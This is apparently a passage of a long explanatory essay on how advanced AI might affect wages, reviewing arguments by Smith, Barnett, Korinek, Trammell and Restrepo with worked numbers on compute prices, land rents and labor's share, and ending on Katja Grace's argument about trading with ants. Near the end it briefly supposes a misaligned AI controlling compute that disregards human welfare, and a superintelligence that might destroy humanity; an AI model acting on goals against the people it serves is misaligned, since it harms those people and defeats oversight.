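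A legal cap on data centers would bring back the fixed supply of the first case, so the doctor could again earn up to $200 an hour. But permit holders would make $1,990 on each AI hour, unless the government taxed the profit away or auctioned the permits. That would worsen the inequality Smith worries about and give companies a strong incentive to build data centers in any country without a cap.

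### How scarce compute is in 2026

In 2026, compute is scarce enough for Smith's opportunity costs to affect business decisions. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was not pursuing some projects because it lacked compute. He reports that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48 percent in two months, to $4.08 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year contract for an older chip, the Nvidia H100, also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange such rentals, so it knows the market well but also has a financial interest in it.

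Demand for computing power seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures both in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. It estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it comes from proxies such as Google's traffic and ignores differences in model size.

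The supply of computing power is still growing very quickly by the standards of most industries. Epoch AI finds that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Better hardware has also made the capacity for running AI agents grow faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute.

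How the supply of computing power compares with the supply of human labor depends on which AI model is used. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would supply as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. The world has more than three billion workers, so on these figures there would still be plenty for people to do, even if every agent could do any job. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and an agent may get much more done in an hour than a person does.

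### What a given capability costs

A worker competes with the cheapest AI that can do the job, which may not be the best AI available. The price of a given level of performance has fallen much faster than chip rents have risen. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

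These declines came before the 2026 shortage and reflect cheaper chips as well as more efficient models, so they may not continue at the same pace. But H100 rents rose only 38 percent. If a task needs a ninth as much compute after a year, it is still 85 percent cheaper at the higher rent. Epoch AI expects something similar in the shortage it forecasts. Access to the best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller models, which would soon match today's best.

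Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what an AI hour costs. Epoch AI calculates that the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in its model could generate 500 million tokens a second on jobs with very long inputs, or about 147 a second per chip, if they all ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. An agent generating 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in the calculation, would use about a quarter of a chip. At Tunguz's price of $4.08 per chip per hour, the agent would cost about a dollar an hour.

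If a model with the same running costs as Kimi K2.6 could do a person's job equally well, a shortage of computing power would have to raise chip rents about twentyfold before an employer would pay that person $20 an hour. Rents rose far less than that in early 2026. The estimate leaves out idle time and the provider's profit, and it is not a forecast of wages, because Kimi K2.6 cannot do most people's jobs.

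### Temporary shortage and permanent scarcity

Smith's argument depends on compute staying scarce, but shortages usually encourage companies to increase supply. The H100 shortage of 2023 and early 2024 ended when suppliers caught up with their orders. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a post on the vendor Introl's blog, reports that rents fell by 64 percent. Rents started rising again within months, so the end of one shortage does not rule out another. But buyers still pay well above the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI notes that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which earns relatively high margins. Those margins give rivals a reason to make more chips.

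The current shortage could nevertheless last for years. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on Newman's blog, explains that when the AI boom began, the chip industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Factories could switch to AI chips quickly, but only once, so further growth needs new factories and a great deal of money. AI companies and their suppliers already invest almost $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that building compute any faster would require dramatic economic changes.

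Demand cannot keep growing tenfold a year at constant prices for long either. A market worth $100 billion would reach $100 trillion in three years, which is close to the world's annual output. Before then, either demand slows or AI has to make the economy grow extraordinarily fast. In the meantime, people whose work competes with AI could benefit from the shortage. For Smith's argument to hold permanently, supply would have to stop growing even when an additional AI hour sold for far more than it cost to produce.

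A law or a physical limit could have that effect, but many physical limits would also affect people. Memory chips are an early example. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types, which phones and laptops also use, to be four and five times higher in early 2026 than a year before. Electricity may be next. In January 2026, AI's power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak usage, according to an earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

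Land is a much less immediate problem. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Andy Masley, who points out that between 2000 and 2024 American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado and still grew more food than ever. That was 77 times as much land as all data centers are likely to occupy in 2028, although they would fill it if their land use doubled a little over six times.

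## Matthew Barnett's argument that wages could fall below subsistence

Smith's argument depends on something being scarce for AI but not for people. In his January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considered inputs that both AI and people need, such as factories, land and energy. He argued that AI workers could multiply until a person's wage no longer buys enough food, even though people would still have a comparative advantage in something.

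The economist Anton Korinek (2021) had similarly argued that if AI machines can replace workers, the cost of using the machines sets the wage, and that cost may be less than a person needs to live on.

### How extra workers lower the wage

Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more hour of work, which here is:

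wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

The wage falls as L grows, because a is less than 1, and rises with more capital or better technology. An AI that can do every human task counts as labor in this formula, so adding AI workers lowers wages just as adding people does.

Barnett thinks the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the factories and infrastructure they work with. AI workers can multiply as fast as manufacturers make hardware, while doubling the American railroad network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. If factories and roads grow far more slowly than the number of AI workers, wages crash.

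If capital keeps up with labor, the effect on the wage depends on the sum of a and b. When they add up to 1 (constant returns to scale), doubling both inputs doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. When they add up to less than 1 (decreasing returns), doubling both inputs less than doubles output, and the wage falls. Barnett expects decreasing returns because production also needs things that investment cannot add to, such as land. He points to the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew but farmland did not, and most people stayed close to subsistence. *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) had already modeled humans and machines as two populations living off the same fixed land and energy.

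Barnett's argument therefore holds only if AI replaces people in every task, AI labor grows faster than some other essential input, and technology improves too slowly to make up the difference.

### A thousandfold more labor

Barnett illustrates the formula with invented numbers, but realistic ones show how much the wage depends on which inputs are scarce. If labor earns 65 percent of all income and other inputs earn 35 percent, a is 0.65. If AI then multiplies labor by 1,000 while the other inputs stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.35), or 0.089, which is an 11-fold cut. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a wage formula of the same form for AI that is a perfect substitute for labor.

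If capital also grows a thousandfold and only land, with a 5 percent share of income, stays fixed, the wage falls to about 0.71 times its original level (1,000^(−0.05)).

| | All other inputs fixed (35% share) | Only land fixed (5% share) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | rises 89-fold | rises 708-fold |
| Wage | falls 11-fold | falls 1.4-fold |
| Rise in general productivity that offsets the fall | 11-fold | 1.4-fold |
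| Time this takes at 1% a year | 243 years | 35 years |
| Yearly growth that achieves it in 15 years | 17.5% | 2.3% |

If computing power kept growing at its recent pace, a thousandfold rise in the labor supply would take roughly fifteen years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Getting from 10 million to a thousand times the world's three billion workers would take about 18 more doublings.

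Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labor-augmenting technology, which increases the effective labor each worker supplies, at about 2 percent a year in developed countries. With a 65 percent labor share, that growth is equivalent to general productivity growth of about 1.3 percent a year. To keep wages level over the 15 years, productivity would have to grow more than ten times that fast in the first case but less than twice that fast in the second.

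The first case is too pessimistic for a period that long, because AI workers could build factories. Barnett calls this version of the argument imprecise and expects labor, capital and technology to grow together. Fixed land alone has little effect on wages in this formula, since labor and capital would have to grow by a factor of 10^21 to cut wages 11-fold.

But the formula also assumes that the economy can keep using less land per unit of output, so that land's share of income stays at 5 percent. If land is harder to replace, with an elasticity of substitution between land and everything else of 0.5 instead of the formula's 1, the same thousandfold growth raises land's share from 5 to 98 percent and cuts the wage about 2,600-fold. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and their share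 is not appreciably rising. This is reasonable evidence about the present economy, but that economy has never grown a thousandfold in 15 years.

### What Barnett's odds rest on

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He did not calculate these figures from the formula.

The earlier figure depends on whether innovation raises wages faster than crowding lowers them. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to raise wages, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives. He also allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to let AI systems make decisions in government and management.

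Over the longer term, he expects innovation to run out. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding AI workers will push wages down even if capital grows just as fast.

In an economy of humans, subsistence sets a floor on wages, because starvation shrinks the workforce until wages recover. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working for whatever covers their running costs, so human starvation would do little to reduce the supply of labor. Barnett thinks those costs could be far below a person's. Even on hardware no more efficient than the brain, an AI that never tires or loses concentration would do more work with the same energy.

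Barnett's point about physical limits is convincing, but it gives little indication of when wages might fall below subsistence. A century of 1 percent growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is far from any obvious limit. For wages to fall below subsistence by 2125, either AI must use up most of the possible innovation within decades, or crowding must outpace innovation long before innovation runs out. The essay gives no estimate of how soon either might happen.

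### Automation and the supply of capital

Smith recommended the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which describes how wages might change on the way to full automation. It breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Capital, which includes AI, can do every task below a level of difficulty that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

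At first, automation raises wages. Plentiful capital takes over some tasks, and people concentrate on the ones that are holding back production. Later, too many people are competing to do too few tasks. Labor stops being scarcer than capital when the automated share of tasks reaches:

K / (K + L)

Beyond this threshold, a unit of labor earns only as much as a unit of capital. The threshold is 50 percent with equal amounts of capital and labor, and 91 percent with ten units of capital for each unit of labor.

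Wages start falling before the threshold. In an example with ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent. Decades of rising wages would therefore not be good evidence that further automation will raise them too.

Investment can delay the fall in wages by raising the share of tasks that machines must take over before labor stops being scarce. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labor, that share is 99 percent. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep growing in the long run if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent a year. But if machines can do every task, no amount of investment prevents wages from collapsing.

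In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves some that are much harder. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

These collapses would not necessarily push wages down to subsistence. The parameter values imply a final wage of about 36 percent of the starting wage, which would be terrible for workers in a rich country but would usually still buy enough food. That figure is not a reliable prediction. Trammell and Korinek point out that other versions of the production function would fit today's economy equally well but give different wages after full automation. They consider the initial rise in wages robust but say the later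 fall depends on how full automation comes about.

Korinek and Suh also consider two additions to their model that have opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow and people never run out of tasks. If AI automates research instead, faster innovation can make wages grow explosively. They do not combine the two, although Barnett's prediction depends on which effect is stronger. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labor income can survive near-full automation if technology that helps workers, or the capital available to them, grows fast enough.

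### Trammell's conditions

Philip Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that economic theory alone cannot settle whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the share of it paid as wages, and either effect could be larger.

Barnett considers what happens as machines become plentiful while labor-augmenting technology stays the same. The first, second and fourth rows of the table use his example formulas, and the third adds land with a 5 percent share. Wages start at 100, when machines have the same total capacity as the human workforce.

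| | Equal capacity | 100 times the capacity | 10,000 times the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect substitutes, constant returns | 100 | 550 | 5,050 |
| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect substitutes, land earns 5% | 100 | 82 | 65 |
| Perfect substitutes, doubling all inputs raises output by 41% | 100 | 14 | 1.4 |

In the first row, people and machines still complement each other slightly, so each person becomes more valuable as the number of machines grows, but labor's share of output falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. Wages fall reliably only when machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and returns are decreasing. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes a related proof that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

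Trammell and Korinek calculate how closely machines must substitute for people before wages fall. If land earns a constant 5 percent and only the technology of machines improves, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people must be above 20. Tabarrok's figure for workers with and without degrees was just under 2. For an AI that meets Barnett's definition of AGI, the elasticity might well exceed 20 for most work, but customers who insist on human teachers or carers would lower it.

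Barnett replied that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he found them "fairly plausible". Trammell took no position on how likely they were. He added that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because wages could also fall if investors moved capital from equipment that helps workers to machines that run without them. This can happen even with constant returns and no shortage of land.

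The essay on horses used essentially the same model. If capital earns a third of the income from human production and labor-augmenting technology keeps improving at its historical 2 percent a year, wages would start falling once robots improved by more than 4 percent a year. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster than that, though robots for physical work may improve more slowly.

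A commenter on *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* noticed that workers in this model would do better to separate from the automated economy. Self-sufficiency would put a floor under their income, but only if they kept their equipment.

### Who would buy the output?

One critic of Barnett's essay found it incoherent to imagine people starving while machines produce more than ever, because companies need customers and starving people cannot buy anything. But a market can keep growing without serving people who have no money, since the owners of AI systems could buy the output and companies could sell to each other to build more factories and data centers.

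The critic also asked why Barnett treats AI as labor, when machines normally count as capital and capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. The effect on wages depends on whether the machines help people work or replace them. Korinek and Suh treat AI as capital, and wages in their model still collapse when AI can do every task.

A stronger objection is that AI will not take over every job at once. People could move into managing AI systems, as Tabarrok also suggests, and finally into setting goals as owners. These moves may support wages for a long time, but the last one would not, because owners live on profits. Barnett agrees that people could live well on income other than wages, but he warns that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

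The critic's best point is that a civilization that had reached the limits of innovation would be unimaginably rich, so it seems absurd to worry about its wages. This is a good reply to the claim that such a civilization could not afford to feed people. But someone who has only their labor to sell has no automatic claim on its wealth, and land could become too expensive for them long before innovation runs out.

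### When the cost of living rises

Wages can reach the cost of subsistence because they fall or because that cost rises. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and needs $2,000 to stay alive, including $200 for rent on the land that feeds and houses them. If labor grows a thousandfold and all other inputs stay fixed, the wage falls to about $3,560. The worker can still live on that at current prices, but not if the cost of subsistence doubles to $4,000.

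If land alone is fixed, the wage falls only to $28,300, but rent on land rises 708-fold, because land still earns 5 percent of an output that is 708 times as large. The worker's $200 of land now costs about $141,600, and the wage buys a thousandth as much land as before.

General productivity growth does not solve this problem. It raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so even if it restored the $40,000 wage, an hour's work would still buy the same amount of land. People would instead need better ways of using land. After spending $1,800 on everything else, the worker with $28,300 could still rent a little under a fifth of the land they used before, and they would survive if new farming and building methods let a person live on that much.

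Even if wages rise, they may not cover subsistence, because rents can rise faster. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if land receives 5 percent of output and the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages about ninefold but rents a hundredfold. An hour's work then buys about an eleventh as much land. Wages fall only if the elasticity is above 20, but they fall relative to rents whenever it is above 1.

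These rent estimates are probably too high, because the formula assumes that a far larger economy still spends 5 percent of its income on land. Data centers need little land for now, and an automated economy might spend a much smaller share on it. Barnett's own scenario for scarce food is extreme, with AI systems taking up so much of the solar system's usable land that growing food becomes very expensive.

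Energy is different because investors can build more power plants. Trammell considers a robot that does a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. If returns are constant, he says, electricity becomes valuable because it can produce so much, so plant owners earn a lot without making the worker poorer. But the worker has to buy electricity for heating and cooking, so the higher demand raises the worker's cost of living until new plants bring the price down.

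Poorer workers could absorb much less of either change. Someone earning $3,000 a year would have about $2,120 left after the smaller wage cut, so even a 7 percent rise in a $2,000 cost of living would leave them unable to cover it. A reader of Tabarrok's first essay pointed out that about 78 percent of people in Africa, or one billion, already cannot afford a healthy diet.

The two problems also need different kinds of support. If wages fall and prices do not, a fixed payment of $2,000 a year would keep the worker alive. If rents rise 708-fold, the same payment would cover less than 2 percent of the cost. A tax on land rents, like the one in Coles and Hammond's example, would raise more money as rents rose, so payments funded by it could keep up with them.

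## Pascual Restrepo's model of wages set by the price of compute

Barnett's argument depends on inputs that stay scarce while AI workers multiply. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, leaves such inputs out and gets a milder result. Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won’t be Missed* that labor's share of income would shrink to almost nothing after AGI, but that average wages would be higher than before. Both results come from the idea that a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the compute that could do the same work.

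### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, by which he means that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work people do. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. Firms need not automate everything, since some work may take more compute than it is worth. He counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of compute. He thinks enough compute could make up even for a machine therapist's lack of human touch.

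The amount of any kind of work that gets done is:

work done = L + Q / α

L is human labor, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of labor. If α is 50, 100 units of compute replace two units of labor.

The chapter divides work into two kinds:

- *Bottleneck work* has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Examples might be producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science.
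- *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount while the economy keeps growing, without becoming ever more valuable. Examples might be crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin report that economists at the conference wanted a different word for "bottleneck". The term usually refers to work that AI can't do, but Restrepo uses it for work that growth depends on, whether humans or AI do it.

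AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose medical care is a bottleneck and only people provide it. The amount of care stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows, so the price of care rises until it is profitable to move compute into medicine. Doctors can keep working alongside the AI.

This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI and people should each specialize. Restrepo answers that in Ricardo's example only one of the two countries has to specialize. If the other is large enough, as AI is in his model, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which they trade.

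Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. The chapter calls this only an "intriguing possibility", although Fortune (2026) presented it as a finding that most work isn't important enough to automate. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because so many people would be available to do this work that their wages would be too low for firms to gain from automating it.

### The wage formula

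Once AI does part of all bottleneck work, human labor is worth the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skills, output is:

Y = A × (Q + CEU × H)

and the wage is:

wage = A × CEU

Y is output, Q is the total supply of compute and H is the number of workers. A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, which is also its price in goods. CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one worker at the task they can do that takes AI the most compute. People choose that task because it pays best. Workers with different skills have different CEUs. Workers in supplementary jobs that AI does not do earn less than A × CEU, because firms would automate the job if the wage were higher than that.

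Restrepo's formula adds compute and labor together, and in the long run of the model, more compute does not change the wage. In the formula Barnett used, capital multiplies the effect of labor, so more machines make each worker more productive.

The reports and repairs example can show this. Suppose 100 people want packages of one report and one repair. A person working alone needs an hour and a half to make a package, so earns two-thirds of a package an hour. An AI working alone makes 33.3 packages an hour. Once there are more than two AIs, people do only repairs, and the AIs write all the reports and do the remaining repairs. An hour of human repairs saves 4 percent of an AI hour, so it is worth 4 percent of 33.3 packages, or 1.33 packages.

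| Number of AIs | Packages per hour | Income per AI | Income per person | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | – | 0.67 | 100% |
| 1 | 133 | 66.7 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10 | 467 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 33,467 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 3,333,467 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 0.004% |

If the AIs became 200 times better at both tasks, the wage would stay at 1.33 packages. An hour of human repairs would save 1/200 as much AI time, but each AI hour would be worth 200 times as much. If the AIs improved only at repairs until the gains from trade vanished, the wage would fall back to 0.67.

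The price of compute does not fall to zero in this model because the thousandth AI is as useful as the tenth. Compute can expand every kind of bottleneck work in proportion, so owners never run out of equally good uses for it. In the earlier example of the doctor, by contrast, extra AI hours went to less and less valuable jobs, so their price fell. If people eventually had all the packages they wanted, the price of compute would fall here too, and wages would fall with it.

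The chapter also includes a more optimistic version of the model, in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then raises the output of both compute and people, so wages keep growing, although output grows faster. If compute grows 10 percent a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the chapter's notation), wages grow 5 percent a year and output grows 15 percent.

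### A worker's wage at 2026 chip prices

The formula gives a wage in dollars only if we know how much compute replaces a worker. For this, Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's computing power from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and a 2020 report by the funder Open Philanthropy. He gives the range as 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second in one place and 10^15 to 10^18 in another.

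An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in AI work. Customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent one in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If a job needs 10^16 operations a second, an employer would have to rent ten chips to replace the worker. That would cost $27.40 an hour, which in Restrepo's model is the worker's wage. If the rental price fell tenfold, the wage would fall to $2.74.

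| Compute that replaces the worker (operations per second) | H100 chips | Hourly wage at $2.74 per chip | Hourly wage after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $0.27 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | $2.74 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 | $27.40 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | $274 |

Over 2,000 hours a year, a worker whom ten chips could replace would earn $54,800 before the fall and $5,480 after it. A worker whom one chip could replace would go from $5,480 to $548, far less than the $2,000 cost of staying alive in the earlier example. The formula doesn't stop wages from falling below the cost of subsistence.

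The table is better at showing how wages respond to chip prices than at predicting wages. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, and chips rarely reach their maximum speed. The brain may also be a poor guide to how much computing power a job requires, since the Kimi K2.6 agent in the earlier estimate needs only about a quarter of a newer chip.

More efficient software would lower wages in the same way as cheaper chips, because a job would need less compute. In *Discussion*, a response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. They are less confident about hardware progress. Performance per dollar for ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent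 a year between 2008 and 2013.

Chip rents are rising for now. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports data showing that they have risen 35 percent for the H100 since January and 160 percent for the newer H200. A tenfold fall in rents would also hurt workers less if other prices fell too. Restrepo's formula measures the price of compute in goods, so if everything else also became ten times cheaper, the worker on $2.74 an hour could buy as much as before.

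### How wages can rise while labor's share vanishes

In the reports and repairs example, the wage doubles and then stops rising. Output grows 50,000-fold, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of AI. Labor's share of output therefore falls to 0.004 percent, even though every worker is better off than before.

Restrepo gives a general argument that AGI can't lower the average wage. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before, they would make 1 percent of what the whole workforce used to make, because the model has constant returns to scale. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If their wages were less than the zone's output, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the average wage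 must be at least as high as it was before AGI.

The argument holds only if markets are competitive and workers receive the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less. The people in the zone must also be able to produce as much as before, so they can't need anything the AI economy has made expensive.

The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and they think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. People who left for the zone could match today's wages only if they could take today's computers with them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers some support for this worry, finding that, under fairly general conditions, wages are highest when labor's share is somewhere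 between zero and one. As labor's share falls, wages can therefore rise for a while and then fall.

Many people can lose even if the average wage rises. Suppose two-thirds of the 100 people can only write reports, the other third can only do repairs, and everyone earned 0.67 packages an hour before AI. With plenty of AIs, an hour of human report writing saves 1 percent of an AI hour, so report writers earn 0.33 packages an hour, while repairers earn 1.33. The average is still 0.67, but two-thirds of the people have lost half their income.

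Losses can also be sudden. Suppose a specialist earns $200 an hour because no AI can do the hardest part of the job, and then a new model can do it with 20 H100 chips. The wage drops at once to $54.80, the cost of renting the chips for an hour. Restrepo expects such jumps if a lack of better algorithms is holding automation back. If compute is the limit, firms automate each task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and workers move to other tasks gradually. Their wages fall for a time whenever AI takes over one of their tasks, then recover until AI takes over the next. After AI takes over the last one, their pay follows the price of compute down to its long-run level.

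In either case, most income goes to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income out of it, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

### When land or another input is fixed

Wages fall in Barnett's argument but stay steady in Restrepo's model because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, while Barnett expects decreasing returns. Barnett's formula also gives a steady wage if returns are constant and capital keeps pace with labor.

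Suppose that, in the reports and repairs example, making one package an hour takes up one workshop, and there are 1,000 workshops. Without AI, 100 people use only 67 of them, so workshops cost nothing to rent. With 26 AIs, all the workshops are in use. A 27th AI adds nothing to output, so the price of compute falls to zero, and the wage falls with it. The owners of the workshops then receive all 1,000 packages made each hour.

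A zone without AGI no longer helps. The 100 people could still make 67 packages an hour, but they would need 67 workshops, and the rent would take everything they made. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails here. He replies that income from labor and land together would still rise, which is true in the example. If the 100 people owned the workshops, each would receive ten packages an hour, 15 times as much as before AI, but people who own no land would receive none of this.

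The example is extreme because nothing can replace a workshop. When producers can economize on land, as in Barnett's formula, wages fall much more slowly. Land may not even become more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which people buy an automated good and something in fixed supply. Automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if total spending on the automated good falls, which frees money to bid for the fixed one. If people buy so much more of the automated good that they spend more on it overall, rents don't rise.

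Thompson and colleagues consider constant returns a strong assumption, since rare earth minerals, for example, could stay scarce. They say the results hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labor. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage to wages. That is plausible for energy, but the extra supply helps workers only if it grows about as fast as the demand from AI.

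Benzell finds the zone argument naive because it assumes that people can always walk into the forest and make tools from the wood, when a powerful AI might need the wood first. Even so, he and Fradkin both lean towards higher wages. Before discussing the chapter, Benzell gave a 70 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Afterwards, he gave 71 percent.

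### What the owners of AI would lose without people

Even labor's tiny share of output overstates what the owners of AI gain from trading with people. When there is only one AI in the reports and repairs example, trade doubles its income from 33.3 packages an hour to 66.7, while people earn no more than they would alone. When there are more than two, the AIs do some repairs themselves and each earns 33.3 packages an hour whether or not it trades with people, so all the gains from trade go to the people.

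Restrepo's general formula has the same implication. Owners of compute receive A × Q in the long run, regardless of how many people work. If everyone stopped working, output would fall only by the amount the workers had been earning. With 1,000 AIs, four more would make up for all 100 people. If the number of AIs doubled every ten months, adding those four would take less than two days.

Since the owners gain nothing, any transaction cost must come out of the worker's pay. The ten seconds of explaining and checking assumed earlier lower the wage from 1.33 packages to 1.24. With an AI 200 times faster, hiring the person would not be worthwhile even at a wage of zero.

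Compute would have to grow far beyond its current level before human labor mattered as little as it does in the example. The chapter cites a 2023 estimate that puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Eight billion brains, at 10^15 operations a second each, would have 8,000 times as much. If capacity doubled every ten months from that level, the formula would cap labor's share at 1 percent after about 16 years on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, and after about 25 years on the highest. If compute reached 10^54 operations a second, which Restrepo cites as a long-run possibility, labor's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

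*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes that people would become so dispensable. It argues that checking AI's work will become the bottleneck, and that people will be needed to verify results, accept liability and decide what AI should aim for. If AI could not do these tasks, more compute would make people more valuable instead of leaving their wages unchanged. But Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out any work that no amount of compute can do. AI systems might also learn to check each other's work well enough for their owners, even if the public would prefer a person to do it.

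Sports and the arts may be harder for AI to take over, because the audience wants to watch people. In *We Won't Be Missed*, the slides for his chapter, Restrepo replies that these activities have to compete with AI-generated entertainment. Even if people came to value some kind of art without limit, he thinks only a select few would see their wages grow.

All of this assumes that output means what people want. Thompson and colleagues note that the chapter's production function combines making goods with the satisfaction consumers get from them, which is why feeding and sheltering people counts as bottleneck work. A misaligned AI that controlled the compute might have no use for live music or a well-fed population, and it would classify work as bottleneck or supplementary according to its own goals. Fradkin similarly says that people and AIs might value space exploration very differently.

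## Why people do not trade with ants

Some people hope that a superintelligence would trade with humanity instead of destroying it. A common reply is that people don't trade with ants, which suggests that a strong enough party has no use for a weak one and can take whatever it has. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at the research group AI Impacts, argues instead in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, and that trade fails because nobody can tell them what to do. If she is right, transaction costs prevent people from trading with ants, and Restrepo's model leaves out such costs.

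### A clean floor for $5 a day

Grace first estimates what a colony of a million ants would charge for a day's work. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so the colony needs 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants might want more than they could get by foraging. She then estimates how much they could carry. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day.

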